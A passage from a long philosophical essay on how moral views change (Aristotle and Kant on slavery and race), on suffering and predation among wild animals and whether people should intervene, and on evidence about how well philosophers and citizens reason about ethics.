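A fairer test is whether the reasons for a change are good, however many people accept them. The three changes fare differently on this test. Slavery's defenders usually had to claim that slaves were content or unfit for freedom, which many former slaves publicly denied, and few people in any tradition would now reopen the question. Lending at interest became less harmful as its purpose changed, though someone who has watched a poor family pay off a loan at 400% a year may think the medieval theologians understood something that their successors forgot. The death penalty is the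 hardest case. The argument about prisons is a good one where prisons are secure, but people still disagree about whether execution always violates a murderer's dignity, and they can't settle that by pointing to the age of the old rule or the popularity of the new one.

### Aristotle and Kant

Philosophers who looked to nature or to reason also defended practices that now look indefensible. In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, such a person can follow someone else's reasoning but cannot plan his own life, so it is better for him to have a master, as it is better for the body to be ruled by the soul. Aristotle knew that some of his contemporaries thought slavery was contrary to nature and rested only on force. He partly agreed, since people captured in war may not be natural slaves.

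The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a common charge that theories like Aristotle's build their own society's opinions into an account of human nature. According to the encyclopedia, Aristotle has an answer, because he holds that a virtuous person acts for the sake of what is noble, which he connects with the divine. But the charge is hard to reject in the case of slavery, because Greeks already owned slaves, many of them foreigners, and Aristotle concluded that foreigners were mostly suited to slavery.

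Aristotle's theory could be corrected on its own terms, because it depends on a factual claim that anyone can check. A person who can run a household or a business is not a natural slave. Aristotle came close to seeing this himself. He recommended promising slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if freedom is bad for them, and he freed several of his own in his will. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda still relied on him to justify the conquest of the Americas. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar, answered partly on Aristotle's own terms, arguing that peoples with cities, laws and skilled crafts were obviously able to govern themselves. Some defenders of American slavery were still citing Aristotle in the 1850s, about 2,200 years after he wrote.

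Kant's moral principles seem to rule out his own opinions about race. His formula of humanity, published in the *Groundwork* in 1785, covers every person. But in 1764 he had dismissed a man's remark as stupid because the man was Black, and in his lectures on geography he ranked the races with white people at the top. In 1788 he cited with approval a writer who opposed freeing slaves and claimed that freed Black people would not work.

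By 1795 Kant was condemning European conquests overseas and called the Caribbean sugar islands the home of the cruellest slavery. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld argues that he had given up his racial hierarchy by then. Others, including Huaping Lu-Adler, think the evidence shows only that he objected to slavery and colonial conquest, which he could do while still believing some races were superior. Charles Mills argued, more radically, that Kant's "persons" did not fully include people who were not white. If Mills is right, Kant's principle needed correcting as well as his opinions, though the correction is easy to state, because it only requires taking "every person" literally.

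Nobody can compare these delays exactly. About 1,500 years separate Gregory of Nyssa's sermon from Leo XIII's condemnation of slavery, and about 1,200 separate Muhammad from the abolition in Tunis. Kant may have corrected himself within a decade, but a large movement against slavery already existed in his lifetime, and many of its members were Quakers and other Christians. The sources also influenced each other, since Aquinas read Aristotle and abolitionists appealed to both the Bible and the rights of man.

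Ottobah Cugoano, whom slave traders had kidnapped as a boy from what is now Ghana, used both in his call for the complete abolition of slavery, published in London in 1787. Kant and Stringfellow could have used them too. Cugoano also knew from experience that slavery's defenders were wrong about the people they enslaved. No one like him helped the jurists of Tunis or the popes in Rome decide what their codes required.

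## Suffering and predation in nature

Aristotle defended slavery by observing that throughout nature some things rule and others are ruled. In his essay *Nature*, published posthumously in 1874, John Stuart Mill rejects all such arguments, whether their conclusions are good or bad. He thinks nobody can learn how to behave by looking at what happens in nature.

Mill distinguishes two meanings of "nature". The first is everything that happens or could happen. People can't help following nature in this sense, because someone who swallows poison obeys its laws as much as someone who eats dinner. The second is whatever happens without human intervention, and people go against it whenever they plough a field, wear clothes or put up an umbrella. Mill lists the draining of marshes among the feats that everyone admires, so hardly anyone can really believe that the natural course of things is best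 left alone.

Mill also thinks that imitating nature would be immoral. Storms, famines and diseases kill people in all the ways that murderers do, often more slowly and regardless of what the victims deserve. He writes that if anything in the living world looks designed, it is that a large proportion of animals should spend their lives "tormenting and devouring other animals".

Similar facts had troubled Charles Darwin. On 22 May 1860, he wrote to the American botanist Asa Gray that he could not persuade himself that a kind and all-powerful God had deliberately created the Ichneumonidae, wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. He felt the same about cats playing with mice. But he also could not believe that the whole universe was the result of "brute force". He was inclined to think that someone had designed its laws and left the details to chance, though this did not satisfy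 him, and he suspected that the subject was too deep for human minds.

### Three claims about nature

People who praise nature may mean that a kind being arranged it, that people should imitate it, or that its order is good. Mill and Darwin weaken some of these claims more than others.

Darwin's wasps are evidence against a kind and all-powerful God who planned the details of living things. They are weaker evidence against a God who designed only general laws, though such a God would presumably have foreseen the wasps. Mill thought that anyone who wanted to believe in a good creator should suppose that the creator had limited power and meant people to improve the world rather than copy it. Adams's divine command theory requires a loving God but does not obviously require an all-powerful one, so a defender could accept Mill's suggestion. Most Jews, Christians and Muslims would not accept it,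 because they would have to give up the belief that God is all-powerful.

Mill's argument is strongest against the idea that people should imitate nature. Even if disease and predation serve some good purpose, nobody thinks people would promote that purpose by infecting and eating each other. Anyone who recommends copying nature therefore needs another standard for choosing which parts to copy. This argument does not depend on any particular view of the is–ought gap or on how much animals suffer.

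Neither writer refutes the claim that the order of nature is good. Most animals could enjoy most of their lives even in a world with many cruel wasps, and Darwin wrote in his autobiography that happiness prevailed. Testing this claim requires evidence about how wild animals live and die.

### What wild animals die of

The best evidence about causes of death comes from animals that carry radio transmitters, because researchers can find the bodies. *Cause-specific mortality of the world's terrestrial vertebrates* (Hill, DeVault and Belant, 2019) combined 1,114 studies of such animals from 1970 to 2018. The studies followed 120,657 mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians of 305 species, and identified the cause of 42,755 deaths. Predators caused 55% of these deaths and legal hunting caused 17%. Humans directly caused 28% in total, including deaths from hunting, poaching and road accidents. Starvation,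 disease and accidents each accounted for less than 10%.

These figures describe animals that people can catch and tag, mostly adults of larger species, and the studies are concentrated in North America. Wild Animal Initiative's *How wild animals die* (2020) notes that the deaths of small and young animals are the most numerous but the least understood, because these animals are hard to track. Among mammals and reptiles, predators account for about twice as large a share of deaths in the young as in adults, and more than 95% of the recorded deaths of young reptiles.

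There is much less evidence about fish. One team estimated that cormorants ate 39% of the young salmon in the estuary it studied, and another found that cormorants and herons took 65% of young trout on their way to the Baltic. Most of what scientists know about insects comes from research on pests. Some insects drown in heavy rain, some fail to complete metamorphosis, and many sawflies die from the chemical defences of the plants they eat.

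The share of deaths due to predators also varies a lot between places. *Predation strongly limits demography of a keystone migratory herbivore* describes a wildebeest population in southern Africa. Predators had killed or possibly killed 97.8% of the animals whose carcasses researchers found by chance. Starvation caused less than 1% of natural deaths. In the Serengeti, by contrast, Simon Mduma, Anthony Sinclair and Ray Hilborn found in 1999 that lack of food caused about three-quarters of wildebeest deaths.

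*A framework for understanding how and why animals die*, a recent paper by Beltran, Yanco and colleagues, distinguishes how an animal dies from why it was vulnerable. Hungry animals take more risks, and wolves may catch a deer because disease has already weakened it, but even a correct record will list only predation as the cause of death. So the low figure for starvation does not mean that few animals go hungry. When researchers in Colorado removed coyotes over the winter, fewer mule deer died from predation but more starved, and no more survived than before.

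### A million eggs

Suppose that each female in a population of fish lays a million eggs in her lifetime. If the population is stable, on average two of her offspring survive to breed, one to replace her and one to replace a male. The other 999,998 die without breeding. If three survived instead of two, the population would grow by half each generation and be almost 58 times as large after ten. No population can keep that up for long, so the average has to stay close to two, however many eggs the females lay.

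| Offspring per female | Survive to breed | Die without breeding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 99.9998% |

Most animals that die in the wild are very young. Because so many starve or are eaten within days of birth, many writers on the subject have concluded that suffering in nature must far exceed well-being.

The arithmetic does not prove this, because it counts deaths and does not measure what the animals feel. A fish egg eaten before it develops a nervous system feels nothing, and nobody knows when a fish larva becomes sentient. Veit (2025), in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, notes that scientists paid little attention to animal emotions when behaviourism was dominant and psychologists studied only outward behaviour, but that interest has grown steadily in recent decades. In the New York Declaration on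 Animal Consciousness (2024), a group of scientists and philosophers stated that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, but they did not say at what age it begins.

Whether the animals can feel their deaths, and how long they take to die, also matter. Suppose that the two surviving fish each have ten pleasant years, twenty in total. If 900,000 of the others die before they can feel anything, and the remaining 100,000 or so suffer for one minute each, the suffering totals about 69 days. If all 999,998 are sentient and each takes an hour to die, it totals about 114 years. The birth and death rates are the same in both cases. The comparison also assumes that a minute of being eaten is only as bad as a minute of ordinary swimming is good, and leaves out any pleasure in the short lives.

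Some people will object to adding up the minutes at all. Scanlon would not let the enjoyment of millions of viewers outweigh one man's electric shocks. Someone who extends his view to animals could say that the two survivors' pleasant years do not benefit a larva that hatches, goes hungry and is eaten. On this view, nature could contain more pleasure than pain and still be a very bad place for most of the animals born into it.

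### Ng's argument and its correction

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a new science, "welfare biology", to study which animals can have good or bad lives, whether their lives are good on balance, and how people could improve them. He also argued that there is probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature, based on the large number of young that die and on a mathematical model.

In the model, enjoyment rewards animals that succeed in breeding and suffering penalises those that fail. Both use some of the body's resources. Natural selection favours the biggest difference in feeling between success and failure that the available resources allow. When the number of failures for each success, *n*, is high, suffering uses more resources in total, so selection should make each failure less painful.

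In symbols, let *E* be the enjoyment that a cost of *C<sub>E</sub>* produces, and *S* the suffering that a cost of *C<sub>S</sub>* produces. The best division of resources satisfies

*nE*′(*C<sub>E</sub>*) = *S*′(*C<sub>S</sub>*),

where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra feeling produced by a little extra cost. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering are equally easy to produce and that both have diminishing returns, so that doubling the cost less than doubles the feeling. He concluded that milder suffering would not make up for the number of failures, and that total suffering, *nS*, would be greater than *E*. He called this the "Buddhist premise".

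Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the conclusion does not follow from diminishing returns alone, because the result depends on how fast the returns diminish. In their counterexample, feeling equals cost raised to the power of three-quarters. The table compares that power with two others when eight animals fail for each one that succeeds.

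| Feeling equals cost to the power of | Enjoyment of one success compared with suffering of one failure | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 times as great | Suffering is 4 times enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 8 times as great | Suffering equals enjoyment |
| 3/4 | 512 times as great | Enjoyment is 64 times suffering |

All three cases have diminishing returns, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles real animals. Groff and Ng think a logarithmic curve is the most plausible, because human perception roughly follows one. For instance, people can see that an 11-centimetre line is longer than a 10-centimetre one, but can't tell 101 centimetres from 100. The appendix to *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* works through this case and again finds that either suffering or enjoyment can predominate. The balance leans further towards suffering in animals with more resources for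 feeling, which may mean those with more intense experiences.

The correction removes a reason to think that suffering predominates, but gives no reason to think that enjoyment does. The model may also be wrong about what feelings are for. Groff and Ng accept that it would be less informative if emotions evolved mainly to help animals focus on threats and opportunities. Natural selection also probably has little influence on how a larva feels while being eaten. A larva that dies leaves no descendants, so whether it feels pain makes no difference to later generations unless larvae that escape feel the same thing.

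*How much do wild animals suffer?*, Groff's Effective Altruism Forum post about the correction, suggests that Ng's original result influenced many people without their realising it. Forum contributors have continued to argue. One post from August 2025 is titled "Most Animals Have Bad Lives", while another, from February 2026, warns readers not to "overupdate" on evolutionary arguments about the costs of feelings.

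### The case for positive welfare

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, argue that many wild animals may have good lives, though they don't claim to have proved it. Their main complaint is that philosophers on both sides have relied on intuition instead of asking for measurements.

Browning and Veit first consider how animals die. Most predators kill quickly, often with a bite to the skull or neck, because prey that is still alive might escape. Hyenas and African wild dogs do eat animals alive, but even then the animal may be in shock. The explorer David Livingstone remembered feeling dreamy when a lion seized him, and noticed his injuries only afterwards. Rats that have just met a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural painkillers reverses the effect. Browning and Veit suggest that pain is useful mainly after an escape, when it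 makes an animal rest and recover, and would only hinder the escape itself. Death from hunger or disease can take weeks, but they expect the suffering to be less intense, and still short compared with most animals' lives.

They also doubt that prey animals live in constant fear. A chase usually lasts a minute or two, and long-term stress damages the body, so natural selection should tend to limit it. Deer that avoid a dangerous meadow may be cautious without being afraid. Laboratory rats and mice do show lasting anxiety after long exposure to predators, but they could not escape, while most wild animals can at least try.

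Browning and Veit think other writers have listed the pains of wild animals but neglected their pleasures. Feelings guide behaviour, so unpleasant feelings are often paired with pleasant ones. A hungry animal, for example, feels bad until it finds food and then enjoys eating it.

There is a good case that life outweighs the suffering of death for an animal like a deer, which lives for eight years and takes ten minutes to die. The case is harder to make for a fish that lives for two days, because it has so little life to set against its death. Browning and Veit deny that having many short-lived young must involve a great deal of suffering, but how much it involves depends heavily on whether the young are sentient. Since most animals that hatch belong to species of this kind, the evidence does not support a confident claim that nature's order is good or bad overall for the animals in it.

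### How defenders of nature can reply

Natural law theorists can accept nearly everything Mill says about hurricanes and predators, because Aquinas based moral principles on what human beings are inclined to do when reason guides them, not on how wasps behave.

Mill also argues that nearly every human virtue is a victory over instinct. People are naturally afraid and have to learn courage, and children need years of training to control themselves. Some of his evidence is prejudice about "savages", but the point about children does not depend on it. Aquinas could answer that reason is part of human nature too, so a person who learns courage is developing their nature rather than defeating it. Mill half agrees, since he allows that the "germs" of the virtues may be natural. But he adds that harmful impulses are natural too, and that people need some standard for deciding which impulses to suppress.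 Foot's theory faces the same difficulty.

The Stoics face a harder problem because they believed that a perfectly rational providence had arranged everything. Plutarch reports that Chrysippus thought bedbugs were useful for waking people up and mice for making them put things away. Explanations like these don't address the suffering of Darwin's caterpillar. A Stoic can say that the caterpillar's death benefits the whole, but would have to explain why a perfect plan required it to be eaten from the inside.

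According to chapter 5 of the Daoist *Daodejing*, heaven and earth are not benevolent and treat all creatures as straw dogs, which people used in sacrifices and then threw away. Darwin's example of the parasitic wasps is consistent with this view. The next line adds that the sage is not benevolent either and treats the people as straw dogs. Commentators usually take this to mean that a good ruler has no favourites and does not meddle. That is reasonable advice, but a tyrant could conclude from the same comparison that people are disposable, and the behaviour of heaven and earth does not show which reading is right.

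The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III (1932–2025) gave the fullest ecological reply. He granted that predation is bad for the animal that dies, but thought it helps create most of what people admire in animals. Deer are fast and alert because pumas have been catching the slow ones for millions of years, and pumas are supple and patient because deer are hard to catch. Rolston held that both these creatures and the whole system that produces them have value. He did not want people to treat each other as pumas treat deer, so Mill's objection to copying nature does not apply to his view.

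Rolston applied this view to the bighorn sheep of Yellowstone National Park, where an eye infection spread in the winter of 1981–82. Many sheep went blind and starved or fell to their deaths, and more than half the herd died. The park's staff did not treat them, and Rolston thought this was right because the disease was natural and the survivors would pass on their resistance.

This reply is weak because the sheep that went blind did not benefit. Mill observes that good often comes from crimes too, and they are still crimes. Rolston could say that nobody committed a crime in Yellowstone, and that a world of fast deer and supple pumas is worth having despite the suffering. Whether he is right depends on whether anything besides the lives of sentient creatures has value in itself. Someone who thinks so can call nature's order good without denying any facts about suffering, but they still have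 to say how much suffering that value can justify.

### Theological explanations

Believers in a loving and all-powerful God have to explain why he allows animals to suffer. The usual explanations of human suffering, that it results from free choices or builds character, do not fit animals well. In 1979 the American philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. The fawn has made no bad choice, and nobody learns from its pain, because nobody knows about it.

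An old explanation is that animals began to kill each other when Adam and Eve sinned. Aquinas already rejected this, arguing that human sin did not change the nature of lions, and fossils show that predators existed hundreds of millions of years before people did.

The English theologian Christopher Southgate offers a more promising explanation in *The Groaning of Creation* (2008). He suggests that evolution, with all its pain and death, may have been the only way for God to produce such a variety of beautiful and complex creatures. Mill had already objected to this type of argument on the grounds that necessity could excuse a limited creator but not an omnipotent one, who "himself makes the necessity which he bends to".

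Southgate can answer that even an omnipotent being cannot do what is logically impossible, such as making creatures with an evolutionary history but no evolution. That is true, but it is unclear why such a history is so valuable. Southgate also believes that God gives a new life to animals that never had a chance to flourish on earth. One of his examples is the pelican's second chick, which the parents hatch as insurance and which usually starves after the first chick drives it out of the nest. But if God can give pelicans a life without suffering, he could apparently have started with that. Southgate guesses that heaven can preserve creatures that developed in a world like this one, but could not have produced them itself. This is hard to apply to a chick that had barely begun to develop when it died.

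Another explanation is that animals do not really suffer. In *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw* (2008), the philosopher Michael Murray considers the possibility that animals react to injury without being aware of pain in the way that makes it bad. Some people with brain damage can point to objects they say they cannot see, so it is possible to respond to something without consciously experiencing it. Murray argues only that nobody has ruled out this possibility for animals.

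There is evidence that animals feel pain. In an experiment published in 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues gave chickens a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamer they were, the more they ate. A sceptic could say that the birds were responding to signals they did not feel, but the same argument would apply to a human baby, and hardly anyone would rely on it when deciding whether to give a baby an anaesthetic.

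### Should people intervene?

Philosophers first discussed saving wild animals from predators as an objection to animal rights. If a gazelle has a right to life, people would seem to have a duty to protect it from lions. The objectors thought this absurd and concluded that gazelles have no such right.

Regan replied that lions are not responsible for what they do, so they do not violate anyone's rights when they kill. This is correct, but people may still have a duty to intervene. A lion that attacks a child does not violate the child's rights either, and anyone who can safely drive it off should do so. A better reply is that the duty to help depends on the consequences of helping. Someone who chases a lion away from a gazelle leaves the lion hungry, and it will probably kill another gazelle the next day.

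That reply leaves open what people should do if they could help without causing as much harm elsewhere. In "The Meat Eaters" (*New York Times*, 2010), the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that if people could gradually make predatory species extinct without ecological damage that did more harm than it prevented, they would have good reason to do it. Suffering is bad for an animal whether a human being or a tiger causes it, and he doubted that any particular species was valuable enough to outweigh so much suffering. He did not recommend killing predators now, because nobody can predict the effects.

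Others argue from what people owe each other. According to a review of Oscar Horta's book *Making a Stand for Animals*, he points out that most people think rich countries should fight diseases in poor ones, even diseases they did nothing to cause. He sees no good reason to treat wild animals differently. Governments already vaccinate foxes against rabies to protect people, and he thinks they should vaccinate wild animals for the animals' own sake. Catia Faria makes a similar case in *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022). She argues that nobody would think it wise to leave millions of human children alone if they were starving or dying of parasites from natural causes, and that belonging to another species cannot by itself make suffering matter less.

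Kyle Johannsen, in *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020), accepts that people know too little to do much at present, but he thinks they have a collective duty to find out more. He asks whether scientists could eventually edit the genes of wild animals so that they have fewer young, or so that the young that die early feel less pain. This would deal with the problem of animals producing far more young than can survive. Getting rid of predators would not, because if a female still lays a million eggs, nearly all her young will die of something else.

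The strongest objection is that we know too little to predict or judge the results. The mule deer in Colorado starved once coyotes no longer threatened them, and Leopold saw something similar after people shot the wolves. Even vaccination has complicated effects. Fox numbers rose in parts of Europe after the campaigns against rabies, which was presumably bad for mice. To judge whether that made things better overall, we would have to know whether an extra fox or mouse has a life worth living. Browning and Veit's arguments and the correction to Ng's model both suggest that nobody knows this. Groff and Ng therefore recommend studying the welfare of wild animals while supporting ordinary conservation for now.

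Ignorance is a good reason not to attempt anything on the scale McMahan imagines. It is a weaker objection to small projects that people can monitor and reverse, and no objection to research. The objection also applies to leaving things alone. People already change wild animals' lives whenever they clear a forest, restore a wetland or bring back wolves, usually without asking how individual animals will fare.

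A different objection is that wildness is valuable, so managing nature for the comfort of its animals would make it worse even if it worked. Rolston thought this, and many people would feel that something had gone wrong if vets supervised every herd in the Serengeti. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka give a political version in *Zoopolis* (2011). They compare communities of wild animals to sovereign nations, which may accept help after a disaster but have a right to govern themselves.

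Comparing wild animal populations to nations works well for elephants, which look after their young and teach them where to find water. It is a poor fit for cod, because almost all their young die as larvae, and a nation where almost every child died in its first week would clearly need foreign aid. Wildness may still have some value, but mostly humans appreciate it, and the larvae that die cannot. It would be a more convincing reason to leave a healthy herd alone than to let a fawn burn.

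People have already intervened on a very large scale against the screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of mammals and whose maggots eat the living flesh. Starting in the 1950s, the United States and its neighbours released vast numbers of sterile males, whose mates laid eggs that did not hatch, until there were no screwworms left north of Panama. The aim was to protect cattle, but wild deer benefited too. When the fly reappeared in the Florida Keys in 2016 and killed more than a hundred rare deer, officials released sterile flies again and gave the deer medicine. Hardly anyone complained that the Keys had become less wild. In recent years the screwworm has spread north again through Central America, and governments are trying to stop it, chiefly to protect cattle.

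## How well human deliberation works, and whom it leaves out

Mistakes in human deliberation matter whatever the source of ethics is, since believers have to reason about what a scripture means, and officials had to reason about what to do when the screwworm returned to the Florida Keys. These mistakes matter most to people who think that sound reasoning makes moral claims true, because they need to know whether real people ever reason that well.

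### The order of the questions

Suppose a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In a case philosophers call Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, Push, the only way to stop it is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. People usually judge pushing to be worse, but their opinion of either act should not depend on which case they read first.

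The order in which people read moral dilemmas can affect their judgments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that it affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. They used two cases in which one person is killed to save five from a runaway trolley. In Switch, the trolley is diverted onto the person, and in Push, the person is pushed into its path. The order even affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62% went on to endorse the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first.

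Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effect. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They also added a case called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

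Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of Push and Drop changed less, so the order also affected how many people rated both acts the same.

| Group | Same rating for both acts, Switch first (%) | Same rating for both acts, Switch second (%) |
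|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read Push and Switch | 24 | 45 |
| Everyone who read Drop and Switch | 46 | 70 |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics (either pair) | 26 | 56 |
| All other philosophers (either pair) | 42 | 52 |

The specialists in ethics seemed to do worse than the other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance. Waiting and reflecting did not reduce the effect, nor did being familiar with the cases, claiming expertise in them or already having a settled opinion.

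Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. They can choose a programme that will certainly save 200 people or one that has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

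The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that being swayed by the wording might be reasonable, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing would know the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the wording affected them just as much.

Other results are less discouraging. The order of the cases had no such effect on philosophers' principles in 2015, when 59% endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, on Daily Nous, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann describe testing ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Ethicists also showed some of the biases, but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

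The experiments give reason not to treat a philosopher's reaction to a strange case as strong evidence. They are less worrying for Rawls's method, in which people compare many judgements and revise the weaker ones. Someone who reads Push first and then becomes more doubtful about Switch may be trying to be consistent, as Rawls recommends. The problem is that people who read Switch first reach different judgements. But nobody has shown that changing the order of the questions would lead philosophers to approve of cheating a lender or torturing a child, and Rawls relies most on firm judgements, such as that these acts are wrong.

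### Whether reasons change minds

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that people mostly judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In about 2000, he and two colleagues told 30 students a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong, and many still said so after the interviewer had answered every reason they gave. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that many people given this story don't believe the sex would be harmless. If so, those people have a reason for their judgment, which the interviewer has told them to ignore rather than answered.

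Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used the same story in 2012, but added either a strong or a weak argument that the couple had done nothing wrong. People who had to answer at once found both arguments about equally persuasive, while those who had to think for two minutes found the strong one more persuasive. In a 2018 study by Matthew Stanley and colleagues, participants chose what to do in a dilemma and then read reasons for or against their choice, but few changed it.

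These experiments all measured what people said, but in 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a study of what people bought. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, according to UC Riverside (2020), 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

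The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among purchases of about five dollars or more, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* reports that the researchers disagreed about how much of this was due to argument. Videos of factory farms can put people off meat without giving them a reason to think eating it is wrong.

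Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate the effect of an argument from that of a film. All 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a film with footage of factory farms. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no difference. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of the campus purchases that the researchers could trace, and the drop may have been larger among students who saw the film.

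This is the best evidence that a moral argument can change what people do. But the second set of receipts came from only 113 of the students, who may have eaten meat elsewhere, and some may have been responding to what their teachers seemed to want. The behavior of ethics professors is less encouraging. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

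### Deliberating in groups

Habermas thought that people should reason about norms together. The closest thing to a test of this is the deliberative poll, devised by the American political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers choose a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefings. The participants discuss the subject in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Organisers survey them before and after, and compare their answers with those of people who did not attend.

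In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, health care and other subjects. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% before the discussions to 40% afterwards. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. In *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025), Fishkin argues that such discussions can also have lasting effects on how people vote.

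Discussion can push people further apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Each group contained only people from liberal Boulder or only people from conservative Colorado Springs. After talking, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The benefits of deliberation seem to depend on mixed groups, balanced information and good moderators, as Habermas would expect, but most moral discussion takes place among people who already agree.

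Ireland used a similar method for one of the hardest moral questions. In 2016 and 2017, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion, hearing from doctors, lawyers, philosophers and campaigners on both sides. When they voted, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason, which surprised most politicians. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

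The assembly evidently reached a conclusion that the wider public could accept. That is a reason to think its members deliberated fairly, but a Catholic bishop could say that they deliberated fairly and still reached the wrong answer. A constructivist may reply that there is no right answer apart from what fair deliberation would produce. But then the members would have to consider everyone affected, and the two sides disagreed about whether that included the fetus.

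### Do the theories converge?

If reasoning led to moral truth, one might expect the people who do most of it to agree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, the latest available, 1,741 respondents answered a question about the main theories of right and wrong. They could choose more than one theory, so PhilPeople's *Survey Results* also give the share who chose only one.

| Theory | Accept or lean towards (%) | That theory only (%) |
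|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics: ethics is mainly about good character | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Deontology: some acts are wrong even when they have the best results | 32.1 | 19.7 |
| Consequentialism: only the results matter | 30.6 | 21.4 |

Philosophers agree more about particular questions. In the same survey, 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary cases, 75% thought capital punishment impermissible, and 63% would divert the trolley to save five people. They were more divided about eating animal products. 48% accepted eating meat, 26% accepted other animal products but not meat, and 18% accepted neither.

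This suggests that, as Kant thought, people can know what is wrong without knowing what makes it wrong. But philosophers may also agree because they have similar backgrounds. Most Indonesians call abortion morally unacceptable, and few of them would defer to a survey of mostly secular academics.

The English philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) thought that the theories agreed more than their defenders realised. In *On What Matters* (2011), he starts his argument from the Kantian idea that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everybody to accept.

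1. There are some principles that would make things go best, judged impartially, if everyone accepted them.
2. Everyone has a strong reason to want things to go best.
3. Some people would lose by these principles, but the losses would never make it irrational for them to choose the principles anyway.
4. Any other principles would make things go worse, and some people would have no good enough reason to choose them.
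5. So the principles that would make things go best are the only ones that everyone could rationally choose.

If this is right, Kantians should accept the same principles as rule consequentialists, who judge rules by the results of everyone accepting them. Parfit also argued that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so they meet Scanlon's test too. Parfit compared the three schools to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

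The third step is the most doubtful. Parfit imagines that he is stranded on one rock and five strangers on another as the tide rises, and that a lifeboat has time to reach only one rock. He thinks he could rationally choose a principle that required the crew to save the five, though he could also rationally want to save himself. Many people will agree about this case, but it is harder to believe that such a choice would always be rational, however great the loss to oneself or one's children.

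The American philosopher Susan Wolf objects that Parfit's theories express different values. People who care about autonomy may prefer a principle that forbids anyone to push them in front of a boxcar, even if the principle makes them slightly more likely to die in an accident. Parfit could say that this principle would make things go best, since people would hate to live in fear of being pushed. That may be true, but a Kantian thinks pushing someone is wrong because of what it does to that person, and would still think so if nobody minded the risk.

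Parfit's conclusion would also leave much disagreement. It doesn't cover consequentialists who judge each act by its own results, and it barely covers virtue ethics, the most popular answer in the survey. The differences hardly matter for Kant's borrower, because a principle allowing people to make false promises whenever they need money would fail all three tests.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on their source

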